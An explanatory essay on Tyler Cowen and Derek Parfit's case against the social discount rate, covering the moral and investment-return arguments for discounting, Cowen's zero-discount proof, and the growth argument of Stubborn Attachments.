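# Tyler Cowen on discounting the future: "Against the Social Discount Rate" and Stubborn Attachments

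## Future deaths and the moral arguments for discounting

Governments regularly choose between costs today and harms to people not yet born. For example, burying nuclear waste at a cheap site instead of a safer one saves money now, but radiation may escape in four hundred years and kill people. To compare the savings with the deaths, economists apply a social discount rate, the percentage by which a government reduces the weight of a cost or benefit for each year it is delayed. At a rate of 5 percent, deaths four centuries away count for almost nothing.

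Cowen and Parfit (1992), in *Against the social discount rate*, argued that no standard argument justifies giving people's welfare less weight because it comes later. The essay, by the economist Tyler Cowen and the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, appeared in *Justice between Age Groups and Generations*, edited by Peter Laslett and James Fishkin. Cowen later built a political philosophy on its conclusion in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), which makes a case for maximizing sustainable economic growth within limits set by human rights. The moral half of the essay dates from Parfit's earlier work. *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981) contains a short version of six arguments for discounting and his replies, and *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) contains the full version. This section covers the five arguments that are moral or political; the other concerns the return on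 investments.

### The discount factor and the Ramsey formula

At a discount rate r, a cost or benefit that comes t years from now counts for 1/(1+r)^t of what it would count for today. This fraction is the discount factor. Turned upside down, it gives the number of future benefits that equal one present benefit, and Cowen and Parfit tabulate that number for several rates. Some of their figures, rounded:

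| Years from now | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 17 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 19 | 132 | 13,781 |
| 500 | 145 | 2.6 million | 39 billion | 5 × 10²⁰ |

Parfit's figure for the radiation case is slightly wrong. He wrote in 1983 that, at a discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 400 years, and the 1992 essay repeats the claim. But 1.05^400 is about 300 million, and reaching a billion takes about 425 years. He also says that, at 10 percent, effects next year count more than ten times as much as effects in twenty years, but the true ratio is about six. Neither error affects the argument.

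Cowen and Parfit also reverse the case, making the reader the victim. You have just turned twenty-one and learn that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra took a second helping of dessert one evening. Even at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a death two thousand years in the future counts for about one 440-millionth as much as a death at the time of the choice. A defender of discounting can accept that your death matters fully now, but must still say that Cleopatra was right to count it as almost nothing when she took the dessert.

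Whether such numbers are absurd depends on what the rate applies to. Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later, apart from risk, wealth or investment returns, and economists write its rate δ. The rate they apply to future goods or money, the consumption discount rate, contains more than δ. The usual breakdown is the Ramsey formula, after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

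r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they grow richer. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, gives the welfare function behind it, in which an extra dollar adds welfare in proportion to c^(−η) for someone who consumes c. If consumption grows by g in a year, a dollar next year adds (1+g)^(−η) times as much welfare as a dollar now. Multiplying this by 1/(1+δ) for pure time preference gives approximately 1/(1+δ+ηg).

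If δ is zero, η is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the formula still gives r = 2 percent. After 35 years people are twice as rich, so an extra dollar does each of them half as much good and counts for half as much. Zero discounting, in the sense of equal weight for equal amounts of welfare whenever they occur, is therefore compatible with discounting money. The nuclear waste case is a good test because the harm is death from radiation, and the argument that a dollar does less good for richer people doesn't apply to it. Kelleher points out that economists who speak of the social discount rate usually mean the consumption rate, so some of them hold positive rates that Parfit need not object to.

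Small differences in δ matter a great deal over long periods. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), Mogensen traces much of the disagreement between the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern over climate policy to δ and η. Nordhaus used 1.5 percent for δ, which cuts the weight of a person's welfare to 1/1,710 after 500 years. Stern used 0.1 percent, and only to allow for the yearly risk of human extinction. At his rate, the person's welfare keeps about three fifths of its full weight over the same period.

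### Democracy, probability, wealth and sacrifice

Many people care less about the further future. Some writers argue that if most voters do, a democratic government ought to discount the future too, and would be paternalistic if it refused. Parfit replies that this confuses two questions: whether a community is morally justified in caring less about remote effects, and whether its government should override the majority if the majority thinks so. A belief in democracy is relevant only to the second. If a majority wanted an aggressive war and cared nothing about the innocent foreigners it would kill, the fact that most people felt this way would not show that they were right not to care.

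The reply works, but it leaves open the constitutional question of what an official who accepts everything Parfit says about morality may do against the voters' wishes. What voters want is also less clear than the argument assumes. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, reexamines a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick that both sides cite. In that survey, 64 percent of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad. Yet when Frederick asked how many lives a program would have to save a century from now to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent a year. Lloyd's explanation is that people can think two deaths equally bad and still think they have stronger reason to prevent the nearer one. Some respondents may simply have doubted that the later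 lives would be saved.

That doubt underlies the argument from probability, which holds that remote effects should count for less because they are less likely to occur. Parfit agrees that a government should discount for improbability. If radiation escaped next year, we would have no defense, but someone may well find a countermeasure or a cure within four centuries. A great optimist might think deaths from an escape in 400 years a billion times less likely, and could then reasonably ignore them without claiming that the deaths would matter a billion times less if they happened. Parfit's more practical objection is that likelihood does not fall by n percent a year. Some predictions become more likely with time. A given steel canister is unlikely to have corroded through by next year but likely to have done so by the year 3000, and an analyst who discounts for time will treat that risk as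 shrinking when it is growing.

Another argument for discounting is that our successors will probably be richer than we are. The same sum of money will then bring them less welfare, and on some views of fairness even an equal gain in welfare matters less when it goes to someone better off. Parfit thinks both reasons plausible, but they apply only to people who are better off, and some of our successors may be poor. The Ramsey formula already accounts for changes in wealth through the term ηg. Where consumption shrinks, g is negative and the term lowers the discount rate. A world average can hide such declines. Climate damage will fall mainly on developing countries, and a rate based on average growth treats its victims as though they were as rich as the average person of their time.

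The argument from excessive sacrifice has troubled economists most. Without a discount rate, a small benefit that recurs forever could outweigh any sacrifice today, and the present generation would have to give up nearly everything. Parfit answers that people who make this argument believe that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount for later ones, not that benefits matter less the later they come. A discount rate is a bad way to express that belief. His example is a choice between preventing a minor catastrophe soon and a major one much later, where both require the same sacrifice from us. The size of the sacrifice therefore cannot be a reason for preferring either, yet applying a discount rate can lead us to prevent the minor one.

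This answers the argument for a discount rate but not the worry behind it, because Parfit does not say how much sacrifice is too much. Mogensen cites a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which zero pure time preference and an endless future imply that people should save at least two thirds of their income, which Arrow found unacceptable. Part of the problem is inequality, since poor early generations go without so that rich later ones can have more. Concern for equality belongs in η. In the simplest growth model, where output is a fixed proportion of capital and δ is zero, the best savings rate is 1/η, which is two thirds when η is 1.5 and one third when η is 3. Raising η from 1.5 to 3, which represents a stronger dislike of inequality between generations, therefore halves the sacrifice without counting anyone's welfare for less because of its date.

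All these replies have the same form. Time correlates only loosely with things that matter, such as uncertainty or wealth, so a government does better to weigh those things directly. Parfit compares time with space. Our obligations tend to weaken with distance, because we mostly live near our families and fellow citizens, to whom we owe the most, but no one concludes that we may care less about the effects of our acts at a rate of n percent per yard.

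### Special relations

This pattern is hardest to maintain for kinship, which correlates much more closely with time. Common-sense morality allows people to put their own children ahead of strangers, and often requires it. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and the tie weakens with each generation. Parfit concedes that a discount for kinship could not differ much from a discount for time, because our grandchildren cannot all be born before all of our children.

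Parfit still has two objections to using an ordinary discount rate for this purpose. The first is that the discount should level off. Perhaps effects on our children should concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but it is hard to believe that the fifteenth generation should matter more to us than the sixteenth. Once the discount *rate* falls to zero, the *weight* given to each later generation stays constant. Parfit's reasoning implies that this weight is above zero, since we owe something even to complete strangers and should not give our own descendants less. The second objection is that partiality has no place where we inflict grave harms. If the US government expected fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests to kill several people, it should not discount the deaths of foreigners and move the tests to the Indian Ocean. Parfit suggests that we likewise should not discount deaths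 we cause in the remote future.

Mogensen gives the fullest answer, and his title comes from a remark by Stern, who called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ with "some traction". Philosophers who reject pure time preference usually say that a person's date of birth cannot lower their moral status. Mogensen thinks this objection does not address the argument. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that other people have a lower status or that everybody ought to care more about her. His reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they depend on his relationship to her. If the present generation has reasons of that kind to favor its nearer descendants, it can discount later welfare without implying that later people have a lower moral status.

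Mogensen finds Parfit's claim about grave harms hard to believe. It may be permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. But if the one is your own child, your reason not to turn it is far stronger, and many would say you must not. So special relations seem to matter when we decide who gets hurt. He adds that Parfit's own non-identity problem makes it hard to say what counts as harming distant people. A large policy changes who meets whom and which children are born, so after a few centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed had we chosen differently. On some accounts, the choice cannot harm these people because it did not make them worse off. Mogensen concludes only that Parfit's argument relies too heavily on the idea of "inflicting harm", not that these people's suffering is unimportant.

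One can also ask why benefits and harms should be treated differently. Someone who thinks a government may build clinics for its own citizens first may see no reason to drop that priority when the government is imposing a risk of death. Insisting that every death must count equally seems to assume the impartial view, which already implies zero discounting. I think this objection goes too far, since many people who are not utilitarians hold that a state may decline to fund foreign hospitals but may not kill foreigners. But the nuclear tests are an awkward example for Parfit, because the government is choosing who will bear a harm it will cause in any case, and the trolley case has the same structure. The two cases may differ because we expect a parent to be partial to a degree we would not accept from a state. So Parfit's claim about grave harms is plausible for governments but unproven as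 a general rule.

Mogensen accepts that the discounting levels off. Economists normally keep δ constant because a falling rate makes plans inconsistent, with a later generation reversing an earlier one's preference for a policy without having learned anything new. Mogensen replies that inconsistency is a fault only within a single mind. Two people who disagree have not contradicted themselves, and successive generations are different people with different children. This is a good defense of a declining δ, but it gives up the constant yearly percentage that Parfit was attacking.

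Under Mogensen's test, we may favor one person alive now over n remote descendants only if we would also favor that person over n strangers alive now. In his view, discounting at 1.5 percent for 500 years fails this test, because it would mean valuing one of our own above 1,710 living strangers. He suggests that, setting extinction risk aside, the weight on a future life should never fall below 1/500, a level that a steady 1.5 percent rate would reach after about 417 years. In the nuclear waste example, a million deaths in 400 years count for less than a hundredth of one present death at a constant 5 percent, but for at least 2,000 if the weight never drops below 1/500.

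A further difficulty is that a citizen of a rich country is as much a stranger to a poor country's present inhabitants as to its future ones, so kinship gives her no reason to prefer helping the present ones. Mogensen responds by taking the standpoint of all humanity now living. Suppose Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki and a stranger, Zoya, are drowning, and the two parents can save exactly two people, but only by acting together. Neither parent alone has a reason to prefer saving Kasei and Nikki to saving her own child and Zoya, but together they plainly have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. In the same way, he argues, the whole present generation, from which everyone in the future will descend, can have reasons to favor the next one. The floor still applies, because even though no living strangers happen to stand outside humanity, we can ask how we would treat human beings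 discovered on another planet. Mogensen leaves open whether "humanity now" can have reasons in the required sense. He also admits that his view does not rule out very great sacrifices, because large enough future populations can outweigh us even at 1/500 each.

Riedener makes this point in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a 2025 chapter. We ought to care considerably about strangers, so if kinship never justifies caring less about descendants than about strangers, a vast future population still dominates the decision. Riedener therefore looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about living strangers. One is that their lives may be so unlike ours that we cannot genuinely appreciate what is good in them, which would make equal concern inauthentic. But he is referring to people living ten thousand years or more from now, and people who die of radiation in four centuries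 would lose things we understand well.

Lloyd rejects the pattern in Parfit's replies and holds that nearness in time itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save. In his example, a woman in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he has asked would stop the first. A discount rate of about 0.26 percent a year is enough to favor that choice, and Lloyd too thinks the weight given to later deaths must level off above zero. Riedener offers a case against this view, in which the universe will freeze tonight for a thousand years, unnoticed by anyone, and then carry on. You have no less reason today to buy your partner a birthday present for tomorrow, although on Lloyd's measure a millennium now separates the act from its effect. A defender could measure the distance by what happens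 in between, but then the strength of the duty would depend on something other than time.

In the most recent challenge, *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future have rights against us now, but weaker ones than our contemporaries have, because their moral status is lower. They are only "expected persons", likely enough to exist, and Floris holds that this status matters only because being an actual person matters. Parfit's followers can answer that the victims will be actual persons when the radiation reaches them. Floris agrees that their status will then equal ours, but maintains that our obligations depend on their status when we act. The argument does not yield a yearly discount rate. It puts the living first when the interests on both sides are equally weighty, but a grave interest of future people can still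 outweigh a trivial one of ours. A government that accepted it could not choose the cheaper burial site merely to save money, though it might if the money went to living people whose need was as grave as that of the people the leak would kill.

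## Investment returns, impatience and Cowen's proof for zero discounting

The remaining argument for a social discount rate comes from investment returns. A dollar invested today grows to more than a dollar by next year, so a government that waits for a benefit gives up what it could have earned in the meantime. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost, and many conclude that a government should discount future costs and benefits at the rate of return on capital.

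The philosopher and economist John Broome gives an example in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992). A public project costs 100 units of goods this year and yields 107 next year. If the government takes the 100 units from private investors who would have earned 8 percent, society gives up 108 units next year to gain 107, and the project is a bad idea. If it takes them from this year's consumption, the project may well be worthwhile.

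Opportunity costs are therefore real, but a government can count them among a project's effects. Discounting at the return on capital is a shortcut that fails if private investors would have spent their earnings. In another of Broome's cases, a public project turns 100 units into 1,497 after forty years, a return of 7 percent a year. Private investors would earn 8 percent on the same 100 units but consume the 8 units each year. Discounting at the 6 percent that consumers earn on their savings, Broome values the public project at 46 units net of its cost and the private investment at 33. But a government that discounted at 8 percent would reject the public project, because it would value 1,497 units in forty years at only about 69 today.

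Compounding into the past gives equally strange results. *Caring about the Distant Future* (Cowen 2007) gives the example of a thief who takes $1,000 in 1850. At 7 percent a year, the debt reaches about $35 million by 2005, but few people think the thief's descendants owe the victim's descendants that much. Without the theft, the victim's family would probably not be multimillionaires today.

### Goods that no one can reinvest

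Cowen and Parfit object that many benefits cannot earn a return. Suppose that building an airport would destroy beautiful countryside. If the government doesn't build it, people will enjoy the countryside every year. No one can invest next year's enjoyment, so the return on capital is no reason to count it for more than the enjoyment people will have in twenty years.

The same is true of a child's health. Suppose a policy risks causing genetic deformities, and the government will pay $1 million to each affected child. At a return of 10 percent, it must set aside about $909,000 now for a child born next year but only about $149,000 for a child born in twenty years. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate, but it is just as bad for the child. If the government will not pay, perhaps because no one can tell which deformities the policy caused, the lower cost of compensation is irrelevant,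 but an official who has built it into a discount rate may not notice this.

Broome makes a more general objection to cost-benefit analysis, which often approves a project if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they will. He thinks the mere possibility of compensation doesn't justify a project. He also criticizes the British and American governments for discounting lives at the same rate as other goods, although saving a twenty-year-old does about as much good next year as today. He sees no justification for this even within the economic theory they were applying.

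### Where the rate of return comes from

Cowen and Parfit also reply that the return on capital depends on how much a society saves. Investors take the best opportunities first, so the more a society saves, the less its last dollar of savings earns. A society that cares little about its successors will save little, so its return on capital will be high. Citing that high return as a reason for caring little would be circular.

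The essay also claims that, with a proper concern for the future, the return on capital should fall to zero. This shifts from discounting welfare to discounting consumption, and the Ramsey formula gives a positive discount rate for consumption while people are growing richer. In the earlier example, with η = 1 and growth of 2 percent, $100 invested at 2 percent becomes $200 after 35 years, when each dollar does half as much good. Investing more would then gain nothing, so the return should fall to 2 percent, and to zero only if growth stops. Cowen later stated the condition correctly in *What is the Correct Intergenerational Discount Rate?*, a 2001 draft, which says that capital would earn no return if there were neither pure time preference nor differences in the marginal utility of consumption.

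The argument from investment returns still faces the charge of circularity after this correction, but it becomes somewhat stronger for ordinary goods. Even for these, Broome (1994), in *Discounting the future*, finds the case for discounting severely limited. One limit is that goods like the unspoilt farmland in the airport example do not multiply as apple trees do, so we cannot assume that people will have more of them later and value each unit less.

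Because investment returns compound, they also strengthen the worry that zero discounting requires excessive sacrifice. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that anyone who maximizes undiscounted welfare over an unlimited future must therefore keep investing and live austerely. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, replies that concern for the global poor requires similar sacrifices, and that nobody proposes to limit those by discounting for distance. He thinks that if a government may put its own constituents first, that would justify at most one flat reduction in the weight given to all outsiders, whenever they live.

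### Turning one good into another

A simpler version of the argument from investment returns takes three lines:

1. We can transform resources we have now into a larger amount of resources later.
2. If we can transform one thing into another, the first is worth at least as much as the second.
3. So resources now are worth more than the same amount of resources later.

Cowen and Parfit answer with the example of a frog that a kiss would turn into a prince. If nobody kisses it, it remains a frog, and is not as good as a prince. The second line of the argument they are answering is true of things we will actually transform, such as money that somebody will invest. But it gives no reason to value a benefit that people simply enjoy, such as a year of good health, more now than later.

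A defender of discounting can argue by transitivity from the value of money to the value of lives. Suppose a dollar now is worth two dollars in twenty years, and the same sum saves one life at either date. Then one life now seems to be worth two lives later. Cowen replies that market prices only reflect how people trade small amounts, and a death is not a small change for the person who dies. A man lost in the desert would pay more for a glass of water than Cowen would, but we can't infer from this whose death from thirst would be worse.

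If the resources that save one life now could save two in twenty years, then, as Broome acknowledges, counting all lives equally favors waiting, and this might ask too much of the present generation. But the reason for waiting is that two lives matter more than one, so there would be nothing to gain by waiting if later lives counted for half as much.

The restriction to small changes matters a lot over long periods. At 5 percent, $1,000 today is equivalent to about $17 million in 200 years, and a gain or loss of that size is not small for the person who receives it. Cowen concludes that the economic argument does not apply to most long-range policies. His conclusion is less convincing when millions of people each gain or lose a few dollars. Economists can treat deaths this way too, as small risks to many people, and estimate the value of safety from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous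 jobs. Cowen objects that the workers choose their risks, whereas we impose risks on future people without asking them. He adds that richer people pay more for safety. If we value a life at $4 million today, we should value a later life more highly, and that value may rise faster than the discount rate reduces it.

Another difficulty with market interest rates is that future people take no part in today's markets. In his 1994 paper, Broome imagines a trust fund that borrows against their earnings and bids on their behalf, for a cleaner environment among other things. He concludes that we should use a rate below the market rate when weighing their costs and benefits. Cowen thinks this is circular, because we need a discount rate to work out how much the fund can spend. The fund would have almost nothing to bid with at a very high rate and immense wealth at a very low one. Cowen also finds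 it odd that Broome rejects a similar thought experiment in "Against the Social Discount Rate", Cowen's essay with Parfit.

### Impatience

Economists also defend pure time preference by pointing to impatience. Most people would rather have a treat today than next month. Cowen and Parfit do not challenge discounting within a single life, but they deny that it carries over to different lives. A child who will be born in thirty years is not waiting now, so we cannot discount a benefit to her on the ground that she has to wait for it. Cowen also remarks that medieval peasants did not benefit from having been born before us.

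A constant discount rate also has consequences for the past. Broome supposes that literary fame benefits an author even after death, as Shakespeare seems to have believed. We could then still benefit Shakespeare by keeping his plays popular. But if welfare counts for less the later a person lives, at a rate of only 1 percent a year over four centuries, a benefit to him counts more than fifty times as much as an equal benefit to one of us.

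In another example, Cowen imagines a spacecraft that travels at nearly the speed of light and returns to Earth after millions of years, with its crew hardly older than when they left. If we discount by the date on Earth, we have almost no reason to give the astronauts enough fuel to land safely. A discounter could avoid this by using the crew's clocks, but she would then have to explain why the astronauts matter so much more than the people waiting at the landing site.

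If we discount a benefit only for the time its recipient has to wait, a later benefit can count for more than an earlier one. Cowen and Parfit show this in note 15 of their essay, using a discount rate of 5 percent and a next generation born in year 35. A member of that generation who receives a benefit in year 50 has waited fifteen years, so the benefit counts for 48 percent of its full value. Someone alive today who receives the same benefit in year 20 has waited twenty years, so it counts for 38 percent.

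Nine years later, Cowen argued that such a rule is inconsistent over time. He imagines a government choosing between two policies in 2000. Safe disposal of nuclear waste will give 100 units of welfare in 2020 to someone born in 2010, and old-age insurance will give 110 units in 2020 to someone already alive. At a 5 percent discount rate, the first person's ten-year wait reduces the 100 units to 61, and the second person's twenty-year wait reduces the 110 to 41, so the government chooses waste disposal. A week before the benefits arrive, both people are alive and have a week to wait. The government now wishes it had chosen the insurance, although it has learned nothing new. Cowen infers that the rate must be the same within lives and between them. Since nobody waits before birth, he sets both at zero. People who seem impatient may just get more out of a good at one time than at another.

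Cowen doesn't consider one way to avoid his conclusion. Broome, who credits Cowen and Parfit with separating the two questions, describes a method that first works out how good each person's whole life is and then adds up the lives of successive generations. One could discount the later years of each life in the first step and treat all generations equally in the second. The discount would then run from each person's birth, and a government would not reverse its choice as time passed. But at a rate of 5 percent a year, a sixty-year-old's pain would count for about a seventh as much as the same pain in a twenty-year-old. Few doctors would accept that, which makes Cowen's conclusion look better by comparison.

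Cowen has not held this position consistently. In a conversation with the economist Russ Roberts, which Arnold Kling quotes in *Tyler Cowen's Philosophical Opus*, he accepts "positive time preference within a life" and keeps the rate at zero only across generations, the combination he had criticized in 2001.

Because generations overlap, discounting by date also affects people who are already alive. The Crooked Timber blog post *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) gives an example with a pure discount rate of 3 percent and 25 years between generations, in which the lifetime welfare of people over fifty counts for about twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. The economist Maya Eden shows in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* that the social discount rate should be below the market interest rate only if it is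 desirable to shift consumption from the old to the young. Someone who argues for a low rate therefore needs a view about how to divide consumption between today's old and young, as well as about the unborn.

### Double counting and bequests

Two further objections to zero discounting start from the fact that parents care about their children. The first is that zero discounting counts the children's welfare twice, once for its own sake and once through the parents' concern. But if parents gain when their children do well, that gain is an additional benefit. It is no reason to count the children's own welfare for less, just as a husband's love for his wife is no reason to count her health for less.

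The other objection is that families will offset whatever the government does. Broome discusses an argument by Peter Warr and Brian Wright that people who save for the sake of later generations will save less if the government saves more. He accepts it within limits, but it covers only altruistic saving. At most it means that some policies will fail to help future people, not that helping them would matter less. Families can also hardly offset a radiation leak by leaving larger bequests, because they cannot identify the victims.

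### Cowen's proof

Refuting the arguments for discounting does not prove that the right rate is zero. Cowen tried to prove that it is zero in *Consequentialism Implies a Zero Rate of Intergenerational Discount*, a chapter he wrote alone for the same volume. Consequentialist moral theories judge choices by comparing their outcomes.

The proof requires four assumptions:

- We can rank all possible outcomes, including those in which people live at different times than they actually do.
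- The ranking is transitive, so if A is as good as B and B is as good as C, A is as good as C.
- If everyone is indifferent between two outcomes, the outcomes are equally good. Economists call this Pareto indifference.
- Within a single generation, it makes no difference which person has the larger amount of welfare.

A simplified version with two people, James and John, shows how the steps fit together. The last column gives the total when welfare in generation 2 is multiplied by 0.9.

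| World | James | John | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41, in generation 1 | 40, in generation 2 | 77 |
| B | 41, in generation 2 | 40, in generation 2 | 72.9 |
| C | 40, in generation 2 | 41, in generation 2 | 72.9 |
| D | 40, in generation 1 | 41, in generation 2 | 76.9 |

Between A and B, James moves to the later generation, and his life is as good as before. Neither man has any reason to prefer one world to the other, so by Pareto indifference A and B are equally good. Between B and C, the two men, now contemporaries, exchange their amounts of welfare, which makes the outcome no better or worse. Between C and D, James moves back, again without gaining or losing welfare. By transitivity, D is as good as A. D is A with one unit of welfare taken from generation 1 and given to generation 2. If that transfer leaves the outcome equally good, the unit counts the same in both generations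 and the discount rate is zero.

Someone who discounts will object to Pareto indifference when a person moves from one era to another, but she can keep the other three assumptions. Her discounted totals agree that B and C are equally good. But they make A better than B by 4.1 units and D better than C by 4, although A and B differ only in when James lives, as do C and D.

Broome raised this objection in 1992, while Cowen's chapter was still forthcoming. A discounter can say that it is better for a person to live now because she values future well-being less, and the proof gives her no independent reason to change her mind. Broome also doubts that people can have preferences, before they exist, about when to live. He therefore prefers the principle that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off people are. A discounter can reject that principle too, but the implications are uncomfortable.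 Broome notes that clinics can now store viable embryos, so people sometimes can choose when a person will live. Suppose a clinic could implant an embryo today or in thirty years, and the child would have an equally good life either way, with no effect on anyone else. At a 5 percent annual discount rate, the delay would reduce the value of that life by more than three quarters, although the child would be no worse off.

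Broome compares this with discounting for distance. If we give our neighbors more weight than people in India, and a neighbor moves to India and lives just as well there, we must say the world has become worse. Even in this everyday case, Broome could not decide whether the argument succeeds. He prefers a zero rate because of the utilitarian presumption of impartiality and the weakness of the arguments against it. Someone who discounts can therefore resist Cowen's proof, but she has to accept that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone.

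Cowen claims only that the proof applies to consequentialists. People who believe that morality sometimes permits us not to produce the best outcome can accept every step of the proof and still favor their own children. Mogensen's reasons for partiality toward nearer generations are of this kind, so the proof does not refute them.

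## Stubborn Attachments: maximum sustainable growth within rights

A government that accepts zero discounting still has to decide what to do for future people. Cowen worked on his answer, *Stubborn Attachments*, for about twenty years. He summarized the book for Cato Unbound (2019), an online magazine that also published three responses and the debate that followed. He wrote it partly in response to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which argues for a zero social discount rate in an appendix but, as Cowen notes, never discusses economic growth. His argument has five steps:

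1. Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, so we need a way to weigh the gains against the losses.
2. One comparison is easy: life in a much richer society is better for almost everyone.
3. Small differences in growth rates compound, and after enough time they make one society much richer than another.
4. The welfare of the people who will live in that richer society counts for no less because it comes later.
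5. We should therefore maximize the rate of sustainable growth, except where this would violate human rights.

### Wealth Plus

Cowen thinks it is plainly better to live in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, or in Denmark today than in 1930. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he added that people show the same preference when they migrate. He looks for differences of that size, where one society is three to five times as rich as another, because we then hardly need an exact method for weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

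Cowen defines wealth more broadly than gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. His measure, Wealth Plus, also counts leisure, work done at home and a sound environment. An eighteen-hour working day might raise GDP without raising Wealth Plus. Cowen also requires that growth last. His example of failure is Iran under the Shah, where forced modernization brought high growth for a while and then a revolution.

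A reviewer in the magazine Comment objects that the contents of Wealth Plus keep changing and that Cowen never says who decides them. In a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that if the measure includes every good thing, nobody can object that growth will harm one of them. The vagueness also weakens Cowen's evidence, because his historical figures are for GDP. He told Gillespie, in *Tyler Cowen's Gospel of Prosperity*, that GDP and Wealth Plus behave alike for many purposes. That becomes less certain as Wealth Plus includes more.

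Some surveys suggest that average happiness stops rising once a country reaches about half of American income per person. Cowen replies that people in richer countries judge their lives by a higher standard. Kenyans, for example, report being fairly happy with their health care. Surveys also leave out everyone who died for lack of a medicine that a richer society would have invented. But the economist Scott Sumner, who reviewed the book for Econlib in November 2018, would not be surprised if doubling a comfortable person's income raised welfare by only one or two percent, though he still thinks growth is worth pursuing.

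Step 2 also leaves out the people who lose along the way, because it compares two societies only at the same later date. A 55-year-old worker who loses her job to a trade reform may die before the large gains arrive. Cowen concedes in his 2007 article that such people will be worse off. He is still weighing their losses against other people's gains, though the size of those gains makes the weighing easier.

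### Growth rates and income levels

Cowen illustrates compounding with the economist Frank Knight's "Crusonia plant", an imaginary plant that keeps growing forever, like an apple tree whose seeds become more apple trees. Cowen thinks a well-run modern economy is the closest real example, because ideas rarely disappear and people build on them.

Suppose a policy adds two percentage points to a country's yearly growth. After one year, income is about 1.02 times what it would otherwise have been, and after 55.5 years it is three times as high (1.02^55.5). With one extra point, income takes 110.4 years to reach three times what it would otherwise have been. Cowen gives the historical example of the United States, which would have been no richer than Mexico in 1990 if it had grown one point a year more slowly since 1870.

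These results depend on the policy raising the growth *rate*. Many policies only raise the *level* of income, after which growth continues at its old pace. In his 2007 article, Cowen illustrates the difference with light bulbs. A longer-lasting bulb yields a steady benefit, whereas a laboratory that speeds up the discovery of better bulbs yields a growing one. The table shows how many times richer a country would be with the change than without it.

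| Change | After 55 years | After 110 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 10 percent higher, growth unchanged | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Growth 0.1 points higher | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| Growth 1 point higher | 1.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Growth 2 points higher | 3.0 | 8.8 | 52 |

The argument holds even if the faster growth is temporary. Two extra percentage points of growth a year for 55.5 years, followed by a return to the old rate, would leave the country three times as rich from then on as it would otherwise have been. But a small one-time gain in wealth stays small in percentage terms if the growth rate doesn't change, so the argument requires either decades of faster growth or an enormous one-time gain.

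Sumner doubts that governments can do much about the growth rate. He guesses that about 99 percent of growth initiatives raise only the level of income. In his view, science and technology set a worldwide potential, and each country's policies determine how close it comes. Reform might take North Korea from 10 percent of that potential to the 60 percent that South Korea has reached, and then the extra growth would stop. Raising the potential itself takes scientific breakthroughs, which are hard to produce on purpose.

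Cowen does not appear to have answered Sumner, but his 2007 article discusses the same problem. In Robert Solow's growth model, each additional machine adds less than the one before. An economy that loses capital therefore recovers, and one that saves more gets richer without growing faster in the long run. In models with increasing returns, larger economies produce more ideas and so grow faster, which means that the effects of a loss compound over time. Cowen argues that if there is some chance that the second kind of model is right, a policy's expected effect on long-run growth will still matter most.

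That reply works only if we know which policies speed up growth, and Cowen admits that economists know more about what damages it. Sumner's objection is also much weaker for poor countries. South Korea, Cowen's example of compounding, was about as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s and became rich largely by catching up. For North Korea, moving from 10 to 60 percent of potential would raise income sixfold, twice what Cowen's threshold requires. For a country near the frontier, the argument rests mostly on science and innovation.

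### The astronauts and the case against discounting

Cowen says that step 4 does not require a discount rate of exactly zero in all circumstances, only that the chance to create a much better future should be decisive in our choices now. He supports the step with the example of the astronauts who return to a much older Earth, which he had used in *The economics of relativity* (2006), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution.

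According to Einstein's theory of relativity, the time between two events depends on how one travels between them. If a crew flies at 99.5 percent of the speed of light and ages ten years, about a hundred years go by on Earth. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the crew's welfare on landing counts for 61 percent of its full value by the crew's clock and less than 1 percent by Earth's. Cowen avoids choosing between the clocks by thinking of the universe as a four-dimensional block, in which a person's position in time matters morally no more than her position in space.

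He then asks how the astronauts differ from other inhabitants of the distant future. One answer is that they are our contemporaries and we sent them. The example therefore counts against discounting by date, but not against Mogensen's view that we may favor people we have closer ties to.

In the Cato Unbound debate, the philosopher Agnes Callard objects that Cowen never refutes discounting. She says the astronaut argument "reads as a half-joke" and that his case depends mainly on the comparison with space. Cowen did not answer this. The charge is fair to the book but not to his work as a whole, because he had made the fuller case with Parfit in 1992.

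Most people act as though they care little about the distant future, and Hanson points out that such preferences, including moral ones, can be consistent. He is right, so accusing people of inconsistency will not change their minds, but consistency does not show that a preference is justified.

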